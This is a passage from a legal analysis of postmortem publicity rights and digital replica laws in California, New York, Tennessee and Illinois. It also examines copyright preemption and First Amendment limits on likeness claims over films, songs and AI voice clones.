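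Within months, California passed a bill by Senator Sheila Kuehl that was expressly intended to undo the ruling. The law, enacted that September, treats the right as having existed at a person's death, even if they died before 1985, and lets it pass through a will's residual clause. The judge accepted that this solved the first problem, so the outcome depended on where Monroe had been domiciled. New York had no postmortem right, and its legislature had rejected the company's efforts to create one. The company now argued that Monroe had been domiciled in California.

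The Ninth Circuit barred the argument under judicial estoppel, which usually prevents a party who has won by asserting one thing from asserting the opposite in a later case. Judges consider whether the two positions clearly conflict, whether an earlier court accepted the first, and whether the change would give the party an unfair advantage. The company said Frosch had been wrong and had wanted to avoid tax. The judges replied that estoppel does not require a deliberate lie, and that the company's account suggested he had told one. They also held that Frosch's statements bound the company because it had received its rights from the estate he represented.

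The judges did not need to weigh the evidence about where Monroe had meant to live, because her estate had said for four decades that it was New York. Ochoa (2012), in *Marilyn Monroe's Image is Cast Into the Public Domain*, notes that she earned her estate $27 million in 2011. Frosch could hardly have known in the 1960s that a tax argument would make the estate lose a right California did not create until 1984. Executors today can see the risk, so before they tell a tax authority where a performer lived, they need to check which states would let the heirs control a digital replica.

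### Hendrix and the states that disregard domicile

Jimi Hendrix was also domiciled in New York when he died in 1970. His heir's companies, together called Experience Hendrix, tried to use Washington's Personality Rights Act against a competitor, but a court ruled that New York law applied and that no right had survived his death. Washington's legislature then amended the Act in 2008 to cover everyone, living or dead, "regardless of place of domicile".

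Andrew Pitsicalis licensed pictures of Hendrix for clothing, posters and household goods. Experience Hendrix sued him for trademark infringement, and he asked the court to declare that the company had no publicity rights under the Washington Act. The trial judge agreed with Pitsicalis that the amended Act was unconstitutional. The judge thought Washington had too little connection with the dispute to displace New York law, and that the Act would regulate sales taking place entirely in other states.

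In *Experience Hendrix LLC, et al v. HendrixLicensing.com Ltd, et al* (2014), the Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the decision. Pitsicalis's complaint concerned goods that he and his licensees wanted to sell in Washington, including through the retailer Spencer's Gifts. The court held that a state has enough interest in sales within its borders to apply its own law to them. It did not decide whether other states must recognise rights that Washington gives to people domiciled elsewhere. An amended opinion that August reached the same result on the Act, according to FindLaw (2014).

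The Ninth Circuit denied a postmortem right to Monroe's estate and upheld one for Hendrix's, although both were New Yorkers. The decisions are consistent because Washington's statute explicitly replaces the domicile rule and California's does not. Indiana is a harder comparison because its statute also applies regardless of domicile, and Monroe's licensing agent had made a claim under it too. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in a footnote that New York law governed what Monroe could leave in her will, and that she could not have left a right that ended when she died.

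That footnote may not settle the matter, because in it the Ninth Circuit did not discuss the wording of a 2012 Indiana amendment. The amendment, reproduced in FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 32. Property § 32-36-1-8* (2024), treats the rights of people who died before July 1994 as having existed from the date of death. An estate could argue that Indiana has now given New Yorkers the retroactive rights that California gave only to its own residents, but a judge might answer that Indiana cannot rewrite New York's inheritance law.

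*Jurisdictional Haze* argues that Indiana's and Washington's extensions are unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is strongest for physical goods, which a seller can keep out of a state. A video posted online reaches every state unless the publisher blocks viewers by location, so an order based on Washington law could in practice remove it everywhere. The trial judge was worried about a similar effect on other states.

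Alabama takes a third approach, according to INTA (2019), a survey by the International Trademark Association. Its law covers people who lived in the state at any time, died there, or had their estates probated there. A singer who left Alabama as a child might therefore qualify.

### From advertisements to films and songs

Until recently, an estate with a valid postmortem right could usually do little about an unauthorised film or song. California's original rule covers the use of a dead person's identity on products or to sell them, but it generally doesn't count films, musical compositions or television programmes as products. Indiana exempts similar works. A company needed the estate's consent to put a dead actor's likeness in a car advertisement, but a studio generally didn't need it to use the likeness for a part in a new film.

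The digital replica statutes close some of this gap. In 2024, Drake released a song with an AI imitation of the late Tupac Shakur's voice. According to an article from the New York State Bar Association, California's older rule would probably not have covered the song, because Drake was not using the voice to sell a product. The state's newer rule does not require a commercial use.

### California's AB 1836

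AB 1836 (text in AGORA's *California AB 1836*, 2024) added the newer rule to section 3344.1, effective January 2025. Anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a digital replica of a dead personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording, without the rights holder's consent, owes the greater of $10,000 or actual damages. The minimum under the older rule is $750.

The statute defines a digital replica as a highly realistic computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The person must not have performed in the work, or the maker must have materially altered the "fundamental character" of their performance. The definition excludes sampling, remixing and remastering that the copyright holder has authorised. A studio can therefore restore an old film without asking the actor's heirs, but it may need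 their consent to give the actor a different part or new dialogue.

Five kinds of use need no consent:

- news, public affairs and sports coverage
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- portrayals of the person as themselves in a documentary, historical or biographical work, even if it is partly fictionalised
- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for any of these

The third exemption does not apply if the maker deliberately creates the false impression that the work is an authentic recording of the person. For example, a biopic about a dead singer could use a replica in recording studio scenes, but the producers would lose the exemption if they released one of those scenes as newly discovered footage and viewers believed it was real.

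The new liability rule covers only audiovisual works and sound recordings, even though the definition of a digital replica includes still images. An AI-generated portrait of a dead actress, sold as a print, would therefore fall under the older rule, if any. The new rule also has no knowledge requirement, unlike its counterparts in New York and Tennessee. A streaming service that carries an unauthorised replica in California could be liable even if it believed the producer had obtained consent.

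Subdivision (o), an older provision, fits poorly with the new rule. It limits liability to acts in California and describes those acts as uses on products or in advertising and selling. A defendant could argue that a film that does not promote any other product is still outside the statute. Judges would probably reject this reading, since the new rule would then cover almost nothing, but the legislature could have avoided the dispute by amending the subdivision.

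California now protects the dead more explicitly than the living, because Section 3344, which covers living people, does not mention digital replicas. SB 1111, which would add them, passed the state Senate 36–0 and had a hearing in the Assembly in June 2026.

### New York's section 50-f

New York's postmortem right took effect in May 2021 as section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law. One rule covers the use of "deceased personalities" in products and advertising, and another covers digital replicas of "deceased performers". A deceased performer is someone domiciled in New York at death who, for a living, was "regularly engaged in acting, singing, dancing, or playing a musical instrument". The first rule protects athletes, politicians and writers against unauthorised advertisements, but the replica rule covers them only if they also performed for a living.

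The original replica rule applied only to a replica that played a fictional character in a scripted audiovisual work or appeared in a live musical performance, such as a hologram concert. The replica had to be realistic enough for a reasonable observer to believe it was the performer, and the use had to be likely to deceive the public into thinking the heirs had authorised it. A producer could avoid liability by placing a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and in any related advertisement showing the replica, even if the estate objected to the film itself.

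Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 11 December 2025 that took effect the same day, according to the law firm MSK. The amendment, New York State Senate bill *S. 8391* (2025), removes the disclaimer rule and the need to show likely deception. It extends liability to audiovisual works in general and, for the first time, to sound recordings, so a new song in a dead singer's cloned voice can now infringe. The definition of a replica now closely follows California's.

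The amendment broadens the law in three ways, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026), but it also narrows the law in two. Defendants are now liable only if they know that the work uses a digital replica and that the rights holder has not authorised it. A deceased performer must now also be a deceased "personality", whose identity had commercial value at death or because of it. Under the old definition, regular paid work as a performer was enough. A background actor whose face a studio scanned might have qualified before the amendment and fail to qualify now, although the heirs could argue that the studio's interest in the scan shows that the actor's identity had commercial value.

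An injured estate can recover the greater of $2,000 or its actual losses, plus the defendant's profits from the use and possibly punitive damages. Online services that sell or license visual and audiovisual works were previously exempt if their terms did not authorise users to break the law. They now lose that exemption if the rights holder notifies them of an unauthorised replica and they do not remove it as soon as feasible.

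New York's exemptions resemble California's, but one is broader. New York exempts a portrayal of a performer "as themself", even if partly fictionalised, except in a live musical performance. California limits the equivalent exemption to documentary, historical or biographical portrayals and excludes fake recordings. A record label that released a new song in a dead singer's cloned voice, under the singer's name, might argue that New York's exemption covers it. Judges may well read the exemption more narrowly, because otherwise the amendment's coverage of sound recordings would have little effect.

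### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee passed its first right of publicity statute in 1984, largely to secure the postmortem rights of Elvis Presley, who had died in 1977, according to *Tennessee*, in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity. The statute covered names, photographs and likenesses but did not mention voices. Rothman, in *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, calls the omission surprising in a state with such a large recording industry.

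On 1 July 2024, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, renamed Tennessee's 1984 statute and changed much of its substance. The text in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024) defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. Because the simulation need not be computer-generated, the Act apparently covers human sound-alikes, and a recording by a skilled Presley impersonator could fall within it. The replica rules in California and New York do not cover human sound-alikes because they define replicas as computer-generated.

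The Act creates three kinds of liability. The first is for knowingly using someone's identity in advertising, selling or fundraising without consent. The second is for publishing, performing or otherwise making available a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person or their heirs did not authorise it. This second kind applies to films, songs and still images, and the use does not have to be commercial. *The ELVIS Act*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that even non-commercial deepfakes could create liability.

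The third concerns tools. A company is liable for distributing software or another technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, if it knows that making that output available is unauthorised. An app built to turn any text into audio in Johnny Cash's voice fits this description. A general music generator is a harder case, because it can do much more than produce one person's voice. A plaintiff might argue that each cloned voice in a catalogue is a separate tool. That argument would work better against a service that sells named voice models than against one that accepts any prompt.

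The Act lets record companies sue as well as performers, if they have a contract for a recording artist's exclusive services or an exclusive licence to distribute the artist's recordings. California has a similar provision for professional musicians. Labels can use these provisions to sue over imitations, which their copyright in a recording does not cover.

Exemptions cover news, criticism, parody, portrayals of people as themselves and incidental uses, but only to the extent that the First Amendment already protects them. A film-maker can therefore learn less from this list than from California's.

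Tennessee's term depends on commercial use. For the first ten years after death, the right belongs to the heirs whether or not they use it. After that, anyone who can prove two years of commercial non-use can end it. The ELVIS Act makes this difficult to prove, because "use" includes the commercial availability of a recording or film in which people can readily identify the performer. The heirs of a singer whose albums remain on a streaming service could keep the right indefinitely without doing anything. The wording is slightly unclear, since it refers to non-use by the heirs but to availability in general, and a record company often keeps the albums on sale.

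The right might not end even then, because Tennessee's courts have also recognised a common-law postmortem right (*The Wonder of Two*, University of Chicago Law Review). The state's highest court has not ruled on this common-law right, and Rothman's guide describes its boundaries as unclear.

### Illinois's HB 4875

Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act through HB 4875, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The amendment bars people from distributing to the public a sound recording or audiovisual work that they actually know contains an unauthorised digital replica. The definition covers a replica that a reasonable person would believe is the individual's voice, image or likeness. Someone who materially helps another person commit a violation after learning of it can also be liable.

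The Illinois rule, like those in California, New York and Tennessee, covers works that aren't advertisements. The Illinois Act defines "individual" to include dead people, but its 50-year postmortem term protects only those who died after the Act took effect in 1999. The heirs of a blues singer who died in Chicago in 1983, for example, would have difficulty using it.

### One clip, four performers

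Suppose a producer uses AI to make a one-minute scene in which a dead film star plays a detective and speaks new dialogue. The producer knows the star's heir has not consented, and streams the scene throughout the United States in December 2026 as part of a fictional film. Later, a car company uses the same scene in an advertisement. The star could be any of four people, all equally famous, who each left everything to a daughter who registered her claim wherever the law required it. They differ only in where they were domiciled and when they died.

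| Domicile and year of death | The scene in the film | The scene in the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| California, 1970 | Claim under AB 1836 for at least $10,000; the right lasts until 2040 | Claim under California's older rule for at least $750 |
| New York, 1970 | No claim in New York or, under the domicile rule, in California | No claim in either state; a possible claim over showings in Indiana or Washington |
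| New York, 2022 | Claim under section 50-f for at least $2,000; the right lasts until 2062 | Claim under section 50-f for at least $2,000 |
| Wisconsin, 2022 | No claim in Wisconsin or, under the domicile rule, in California | No claim in either state; a possible claim over showings in Indiana or Washington |

Indiana's and Washington's statutes give the second and fourth daughters a claim only over the advertisement, because both exempt films. Those claims are also uncertain. The Ninth Circuit has upheld Washington's approach for goods sold in the state, but a footnote in its Monroe opinion suggests the opposite result for Indiana.

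These two daughters might also try Tennessee, since the ELVIS Act broadly covers voices and films and has no domicile requirement. But unlike Washington's statute, it doesn't override the law of the domicile. A Tennessee judge could apply that law, as courts usually do, and find that the daughters had inherited no right to enforce.

The film's release date also matters. If the producer had released it in 2024, a disclaimer in the credits could have defeated a claim by the daughter of the New Yorker who died in 2022. The Californian's daughter would have had no claim over the film, because AB 1836 was not yet in force.

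### Heirs and performers left out

New York's law excludes everyone who died before 29 May 2021, including many of the best-known performers of the twentieth century, such as Monroe and Hendrix. The 2025 amendment widened the replica rule but did not change that date.

In California and New York, the right ends if the performer did not transfer it and left no surviving relatives of the kinds the statute lists. California's list includes spouses, children, grandchildren and parents, but not siblings. If several relatives share the right, those holding more than half of it must agree before anyone can exercise it. Heirs may learn of the registration requirement only after a replica has spread widely, when it is too late to recover damages for the earlier uses.

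Heirs may also find that a studio or manager owns the performer's publicity rights, because both states preserve contracts that transferred those rights during the performer's life. The California committee's analysis quotes Rothman's observation that aspiring actors, models and musicians routinely sign long or perpetual assignments to get work. AB 2602, which California passed alongside AB 1836, makes some replica clauses unenforceable, including those that describe the intended uses too vaguely. But a broad assignment of publicity rights from decades ago might not mention replicas, and the heirs would then have to argue about whether it covers them.

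## When copyright law displaces a publicity claim

Federal law can preempt a performer's otherwise valid publicity claim under state law. Defendants usually raise this defence when the performer's face or voice appears in a recording that someone else owns. Section 301 of the Copyright Act expressly displaces some state claims. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause also displaces a state law that conflicts with the purposes of a federal one, even if no statute expressly displaces it. Neither rule affects a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, because that Act is federal law.

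### The two questions in section 301

Section 301(a) displaces a publicity claim only if two conditions hold. The claim must concern a work within "the subject matter of copyright", such as a song, film, photograph or sound recording. The state right must also be "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights" of a copyright owner, which are mainly the rights to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display the work.

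According to the House committee's 1976 report on the Copyright Act, the subject matter of copyright includes works that copyright does not protect, such as those too unoriginal to qualify and those in the public domain. A state therefore cannot give a studio new rights in a film whose copyright has expired.

Performers argue that their claims concern a face or a voice, which copyright does not cover. Defendants reply that the claims concern the recording in which the face or voice appears. In *Jackson v. Roberts* (2020), usually cited as *In re Jackson*, Judge Leval thought that this dispute belongs under the question of whether the right claimed is equivalent to a copyright, because a sound recording is within copyright's subject matter whatever the plaintiff's complaint about it. He added that the choice of which question to place the dispute under rarely changes the result.

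Judges decide equivalence by asking whether the state claim requires proof of something that copyright infringement does not, and whether that extra element changes the nature of the claim. A trade secret claim survives because it depends on a breach of duty, not just on copying. Courts disagree about whether a commercial purpose is enough. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, held in *Toney v. L'Oreal* (2005) that it is. The Ninth Circuit held the opposite in *Laws v. Sony* (2006), and Leval agreed with the Ninth Circuit, pointing out that most copyright infringers also act for money. His view is more persuasive because most states require some commercial use for a publicity claim, so if that were enough, section 301 would hardly ever displace one.

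### Conflict with federal purposes

A state claim that survives section 301 may still fail if it "stands as an obstacle" to Congress's goals. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), a Louisiana law let software companies forbid customers to reverse-engineer a program. The Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy adapt the program in order to use it, so the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce the state law.

The leading example, *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), comes from patent law. The Supreme Court struck down a state ban on copying the designs of unpatented boat hulls because Congress had left such designs open to competition. But the Court accepted that states may still prevent confusion among buyers and protect trade secrets.

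Leval drew a balancing test from this decision. A judge weighs how far the publicity claim would interfere with the copyright system against the state's separate interest in allowing the claim. His examples of such interests include preventing deception, protecting privacy or reputation, and stopping the sale of goods whose value lies mainly in someone's identity, such as baseball cards.

### Performers who did not own the recording

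The singer Debra Laws recorded "Very Special" for Elektra, which owned the recording and licensed a sample to Sony for "All I Have", a song by Jennifer Lopez and LL Cool J. Laws sued Sony for using her voice and name without her consent. The Ninth Circuit held in *Laws v. Sony* that section 301 barred the claim, because she was objecting to the use of a recording that Sony had licensed from Elektra. If Elektra had broken a promise to ask her first, she could sue Elektra for breach of contract.

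In *Maloney v. T3Media* (2017), two college basketball players sued over an online library that sold customers licences to download photographs of them. The same court asked whether the players were challenging a misuse of their likenesses or interfering with the distribution of a work. It decided they were trying to control the sale of the photographs, so section 301 barred this claim too.

A licensed photograph had led to a different result in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001). The clothing company used a picture of several surfers at a competition, named them, and sold shirts identical to the ones they wore. The Ninth Circuit let the surfers' claim proceed because the company had gone well beyond republishing a photograph and suggested that they endorsed its shirts.

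*In re Jackson* went further than *Laws* because the defendant had no licence. In November 2015 the rapper Rick Ross released a free mixtape, *Renzel Remixes*, shortly before his commercial album *Black Market*. One track combined the instrumental part of 50 Cent's "In Da Club" with new lyrics by Ross, followed by about thirty seconds of 50 Cent singing the refrain. Its title on the track list was "In Da Club (Ft. 50 Cent)". 50 Cent, whose real name is Curtis Jackson, sued Ross under Connecticut's common law over the use of his voice and stage name. Jackson's former record label owned the recording.

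The Second Circuit ruled against Jackson. Judge Leval described the claim over his voice as a "thinly disguised effort" to control a recording that Jackson did not own, and held that both section 301 and conflict preemption barred it. Leval did not think listeners would infer an endorsement, because rappers commonly sample one another on mixtapes without permission, Jackson had done so himself, and Ross had named 18 sampled artists, including Adele. He held that conflict preemption also barred the claim over Jackson's stage name, because copyright owners and their licensees need to be able to say truthfully who is performing. He did not decide whether section 301 covers a stage name.

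Leval knew of no earlier decision rejecting a publicity claim because of conflict preemption. Tushnet (2020), in *Second Circuit finds conflict preemption of publicity rts for unauthorized music sample*, agrees with this part of the ruling, for which Leval cited her work.

The decision is weakest on the missing licence. Leval acknowledged that preemption normally protects people who use a work lawfully. He reasoned that a label may prefer to tolerate an infringement, perhaps because it helps the song, and that Jackson's suit took this choice away. But Jackson's contract barred the label from licensing samples without his consent, so the label could not have approved the track alone. Leval answered that Jackson might have a claim against the label. That leaves a performer relying on the label, which may have little reason to act.

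### Two claims that survived

The Fifth Circuit reached a different result in *Brown v. Ames* (2000), holding that copyright law did not displace blues musicians' publicity claims. A record company had sold their old recordings, with their names and pictures on the packaging, under a licence from a producer who had no right to grant it. The court held that names and likenesses are outside copyright's subject matter, and that the claims would not undermine the copyright system.

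This is hard to reconcile with Leval's ruling on 50 Cent's name, since both defendants used unlicensed recordings and correctly identified the performers. One difference is that the blues albums consisted of the musicians' own performances, and the musicians' names and pictures presumably helped sell the albums, while 50 Cent was one of many artists on a free mixtape. But Leval cited *Brown* only as contrary authority, so a musician may have a better chance with a publicity claim in Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, than in New York or Connecticut.

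The second case involved John Facenda, a Philadelphia broadcaster who narrated films about American football for NFL Films until shortly before his death in 1984. Many fans called his deep baritone "the Voice of God". In 2005 NFL Films made a 22-minute television programme about a new video game, *Madden NFL 06*. It included three sentences of Facenda's old narration, 13 seconds in all, which the producers had filtered to sound more like a computer. Pennsylvania's right of publicity lasts for thirty years after death, so his estate could still sue.

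In *Facenda v. N.F.L. Films, Inc* (2008), Judge Ambro agreed that the league owned the copyright in the clips of Facenda's voice and that copyright law, considered alone, allowed it to reuse them. But he held that section 301 did not bar the estate's publicity claim. Facenda's voice was outside copyright's subject matter, and the Pennsylvania statute required proof that the voice had commercial value, which a copyright claim does not require.

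Ambro took conflict preemption more seriously. Facenda had helped make these recordings, so the league had a stronger defence than an advertiser who hires a sound-alike, as in *Midler*. To decide when a copyright owner infringes the right of publicity, Ambro used a two-part framework proposed by the copyright scholar David Nimmer.

Nimmer's framework starts with how the defendant used the recording. Publicity claims over advertisements have generally survived, while claims over expressive works, such as films and songs, have not. Ambro compared the programme to an infomercial. The programme praised a single product, ended with a countdown to the game's release, and ran eight times in the three days before the game went on sale. The league also earned royalties from the game.

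The other part concerns what the performer agreed to. Facenda had signed a release that let NFL Films use his recordings forever, as long as the use did "not constitute an endorsement of any product or service". Ambro held that this condition preserved his publicity claim, and the estate won that claim. He also said that performers should have the burden of reserving their publicity rights when they sign away rights under copyright law. An actor whose contract has no such condition may therefore be in a weaker position than Facenda's estate.

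Leval's opinion can explain most of these results. He asked whether the defendant gained an advantage from the person's identity, which he called "identity emphasis", or from the work itself. Sony wanted a piece of music, while Abercrombie wanted the surfers to appear to recommend its shirts. The publicity claim is weaker the more the defendant uses a recording simply as a recording.

The distinction is a matter of degree, because people often value a recording for the person on it. In *Maloney*, a customer who bought a photograph of a basketball player probably wanted a picture of that player. Leval conceded that some cases would be close.

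### Section 114(b) and voice clones

A company that sells a voice clone may rely on section 114(b), under which imitating a recording does not infringe its copyright. Courts have not settled whether that section also prevents states from forbidding the imitation.

The argument for preemption, which resembles the reasoning in *Bonito Boats*, is that Congress chose to let people imitate recorded sounds, and a state that punishes the same imitation takes that freedom away. Judge Ambro mentioned that state laws against sound-alike recordings might create this kind of conflict, but he did not have to decide whether they do. In *Romantics v. Activision* (2008), a rock band complained that a re-recording of its song in a video game copied its "distinctive sound". A federal court in Michigan ruled for the defendant, holding that the Copyright Act barred the claim because the sound belonged to a particular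 copyrighted song and not to the band more generally.

The argument against preemption is that section 114(b) limits only the rights of a recording's copyright owner. It does not mention a singer's rights in her voice, which copyright never covered. The House committee's 1976 report also listed "publicity" among the state rights that would survive, as long as the claims contained elements "different in kind from copyright infringement". The Ninth Circuit rejected preemption defences in both *Midler* and *Waits*.

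The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) concludes that section 114(b) does not preempt state laws against unauthorised voice replicas, and that copyright and replica rights serve different purposes. The Office's opinion does not bind judges, and the Office asked Congress to settle the matter expressly.

The Office also found that the uncertainty was already affecting legislation. Louisiana and New York had copied the language of section 114(b) into their publicity statutes, presumably to avoid a clash with federal law. Louisiana's statute exempts a recording made entirely of independently produced sounds, even if they "imitate or simulate the voice of the professional performer". Such an exemption could excuse most voice clones. New York had a similar exemption for replicas of the dead, but in 2025 it rewrote its definition to follow California's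 model. Defendants there now have more reason to argue preemption.

In July 2025, Judge Oetken let the New York publicity claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* proceed. He explained in a footnote that copyright law does not preempt the state's Civil Rights Law because that statute protects a person's identity. His conclusion is consistent with the Copyright Office's view, but it is weak authority because Lovo had raised preemption only in passing and the judge did not discuss whether the state law conflicts with the purpose of section 114(b).

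The case against preemption seems stronger when a voice clone says new things. The state in *Bonito Boats* was offering its own version of a patent for boat hulls, a kind of object that patents can cover, whereas copyright cannot cover a voice. A company that sells Paul Lehrman's cloned voice also profits from his identity rather than from the recordings he made, so a claim against it meets Leval's test for surviving preemption.

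Covers are harder cases. Suppose a producer licenses "Hound Dog", re-creates Elvis Presley's record note for note in a cloned voice, and sells the result as a record. Congress had such recordings in mind when it allowed imitation. *Midler* also involved a close re-creation of a record, but the defendants used it to sell cars. Tennessee's ELVIS Act seems the most vulnerable to a preemption defence, because it apparently covers human sound-alikes and does not require a commercial use. It could therefore forbid an ordinary tribute recording that section 114(b) permits.

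Preemption may also be a problem for the musicians in *Isbell v. Suno*, who argue that training itself used their identities. The training they describe consists largely of copying recordings, many of which probably belong to record companies. Suno could compare this theory to 50 Cent's claim and argue that the musicians are trying to enforce copyrights they do not own. That argument would be weaker against their claims over output that imitates a recognisable voice.

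### A studio with an actor's old films

Suppose a studio owns the copyright in ten films starring the same actor. His contracts do not mention advertising or digital replicas, and he or his estate has a right of publicity under state law. The studio first re-edits the old footage and later uses AI to generate a new scene with his face.

If the studio re-edits the footage into a new cut or a documentary, copyright law will probably preempt his claim. In *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), actors who had not been paid tried to stop distribution of a film they had acted in. A California appeals court held that performers who do not own the copyright in a filmed performance cannot use state law to stop the owner from exploiting it.

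*Dryer v. NFL* (2016) is even closer. Former football players sued over films about famous games and seasons, which NFL Films had made from game footage and interviews. Tushnet (2016) recounts in *8th circuit finds copyright preemption of publicity claim* that the players accepted that the league had consent to use the interviews and objected only to the game footage. The Eighth Circuit, an appeals court for several midwestern states, held that copyright law barred their publicity claim. Fenwick's *8th Circuit Clarifies Reach of Copyright Act in Preempting Right of Publicity*, a law firm alert, notes that the court distinguished *Facenda* because the league had used the narration in that case to advertise an unrelated product. The actor's claim would therefore be much stronger if the studio put an old clip in a car advertisement.

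The studio could argue that the generated scene is a film, which is within copyright's subject matter, and that it adapts the studio's own films. The scene would be within that subject matter even if it had too little human authorship to be copyrighted, because section 301 also covers works that fail to qualify for protection. The actor would reply that his claim concerns the use of his face in a performance he never gave, not control over one he did give, and that the studio's copyrights do not include his face. A judge applying Leval's test would probably agree with him, since the studio chose his face because audiences recognise it.

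The studio might also quote Ambro's warning that the right of publicity should not extend beyond advertisements to artistic works. But Ambro was worried that studios could no longer rely on film contracts alone to distribute their films, and a claim over the generated scene would not stop the studio from distributing the ten films the actor made.

The studio has a stronger case if the scene revives a character it owns, because copyright can protect the character too, but the actor may still have a claim. In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), two actors from the television comedy *Cheers* sued over robots in airport bars that allegedly resembled them. The bars' operator had a licence from the studio to use the characters, but the Ninth Circuit let the actors' claims proceed.

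A scene that combines real and generated material is the hardest to classify. The studio might keep the original footage, which it owns, but use AI to alter the actor's lips and give him new lines in a cloned voice, which it doesn't own. California's AB 1836 would treat the scene as a digital replica of a dead actor if the changes materially altered the "fundamental character" of his performance. A judge deciding whether copyright law preempts the publicity claim might reasonably apply a similar test, because a small repair to the dialogue still uses the old film, while a new speech depends on the actor's identity.

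## Free speech limits on likeness claims

A publicity claim that survives preemption can still fail under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The amendment applies to private lawsuits because a court that awards damages over a film is using state law to penalise speech.

Advertisers have the weakest First Amendment defence. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.*, Justice Mosk (2001) wrote that the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, such as a fake endorsement, and gives even truthful advertising somewhat less protection than other speech. A film does not become commercial speech just because a studio sells tickets to it. Films, songs and satire use famous people to discuss culture and values, and Mosk warned that a broad right of publicity could let celebrities suppress unflattering portrayals that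 defamation law permits.

Judges usually rejected publicity claims over films and songs, so the older law did little about most synthetic performances. In his survey *Artificial Intelligence and the Right of Publicity*, Lee (2023), a lawyer who advises celebrities and estates, applied that law to some examples. He thought that in most states Humphrey Bogart's estate could probably stop a replica of the actor from selling vape pens. Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie might be able to stop an unauthorised romantic comedy starring their replicas, but only in a few states. Tom Cruise probably could not stop a deepfake video of himself on TikTok in any state.

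The newer replica statutes reach further, but the older free speech cases still limit them because a state legislature cannot reduce film-makers' constitutional protection.

### *Zacchini*: broadcasting an entire act

Hugo Zacchini, who made his living as a human cannonball, performed at a county fair in Ohio in 1972. He asked a freelance television reporter not to film him, but the reporter returned the next day on his producer's instructions and filmed the whole act, about 15 seconds long. The station showed it on that night's news, with commentary that encouraged viewers to see it in person.

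In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not protect a station that broadcast a performer's entire act without his consent. The Court reasoned that people who could watch the act free at home would be less willing to pay for it, and that the station had taken the activity that earned Zacchini his reputation, not just his name or reputation. Protecting the act also gave performers a reason to develop new ones. The public would lose nothing, because Zacchini sought damages and was not trying to stop the broadcast. The station could still have reported that he was at the fair and described what he did.

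Justice Powell, dissenting, doubted that anyone could define an "entire act". He thought Zacchini's act probably included several minutes of announcements and safety checks before the cannon fired, in which case the station had shown only part of it. Powell feared that editors would drop newsworthy footage to avoid lawsuits.

The decision helps performers less directly against replicas than against recordings, because the station had filmed Zacchini himself, while a replica usually gives a performance that the real person never gave. The majority also noted that Zacchini was not trying to stop the station from staging its own human cannonball act. A producer could argue that a synthetic concert is like that rival act. But audiences would have seen that a different man was performing the rival act, whereas a replica looks and sounds like the original performer.

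### *Guglielmi*: a film about Valentino

The silent film star Rudolph Valentino died in 1926. In 1975 ABC broadcast *Legend of Valentino: A Romantic Fiction*, and Valentino's nephew, Jean Guglielmi, sued the producers. In *Guglielmi v. Spelling-Goldberg Productions* (1979), the California Supreme Court ruled against him only because it held that Valentino's right of publicity had ended at his death. The free speech reasoning comes from a separate opinion by Chief Justice Rose Bird. Two other justices joined her opinion and a third endorsed its principles. Because four of the seven justices had supported those principles, Justice Mosk later treated the opinion as the majority's view.

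Guglielmi objected that the film was fiction and that the producers had made it for profit, knowing it was untrue. Bird replied that novels may comment on their times as well as factual accounts do, and that newspapers are also published for profit. It made no sense to accuse the producers of knowing that the film was false, because viewers could tell from its title that it was fiction.

Guglielmi also argued that the producers had used Valentino's name only to make the film more valuable. Bird thought judges would become censors if authors had to justify every real person in their stories. But she suggested that a book called *Rudolph Valentino's Cookbook* might not be protected if its recipes had nothing to do with him.

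Bird distinguished *Zacchini* because the producers had told a story about Valentino rather than secretly filming him or taking an act for which he would normally have been paid. This distinction would apply less clearly to a film that used a replica of Valentino, since it would tell a story about him and also appear to show him acting in it.

### *Comedy III*: the transformative use test

Gary Saderup, an artist who drew celebrities in charcoal, made $75,000 selling prints and T-shirts with his drawing of the Three Stooges. The members of the comedy act had all died, but a company called Comedy III owned their publicity rights and sued him.

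The California Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Saderup. Mosk accepted that the drawings were expressive, even when printed on T-shirts, and that they did not advertise anything. He borrowed an idea from copyright's fair use defence to create the transformative use test, which asks whether a work adds enough creative expression to become more than a celebrity likeness.

Under Mosk's test, a work is transformative if the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work rather than its "very sum and substance". The artist must add expression of something other than the likeness. In close cases, judges can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it doesn't, the First Amendment will generally protect the work, but even if it does, the work may still be transformative for other reasons. Judges are not supposed to consider the quality of the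 art.

Saderup failed the test because he used his skill to make conventional portraits. Mosk contrasted them with Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley, which used distortion and context to comment on celebrity. Saderup complained that the test protected mockery but not affectionate portraits. Mosk replied that the law did not prefer one to the other. Fans seldom buy a parody as a substitute for an ordinary picture, so a parody does less harm to the market that the right of publicity protects.

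Technical skill therefore counts for very little in a free speech defense of a digital replica. A studio may spend months getting a dead actor's eyes right, but that work only makes the replica look more like the actor.

The California Supreme Court applied the transformative use test to comic books in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter sued over two villains who resembled them but were half worm. The publisher won because the characters were not conventional portraits of the brothers.

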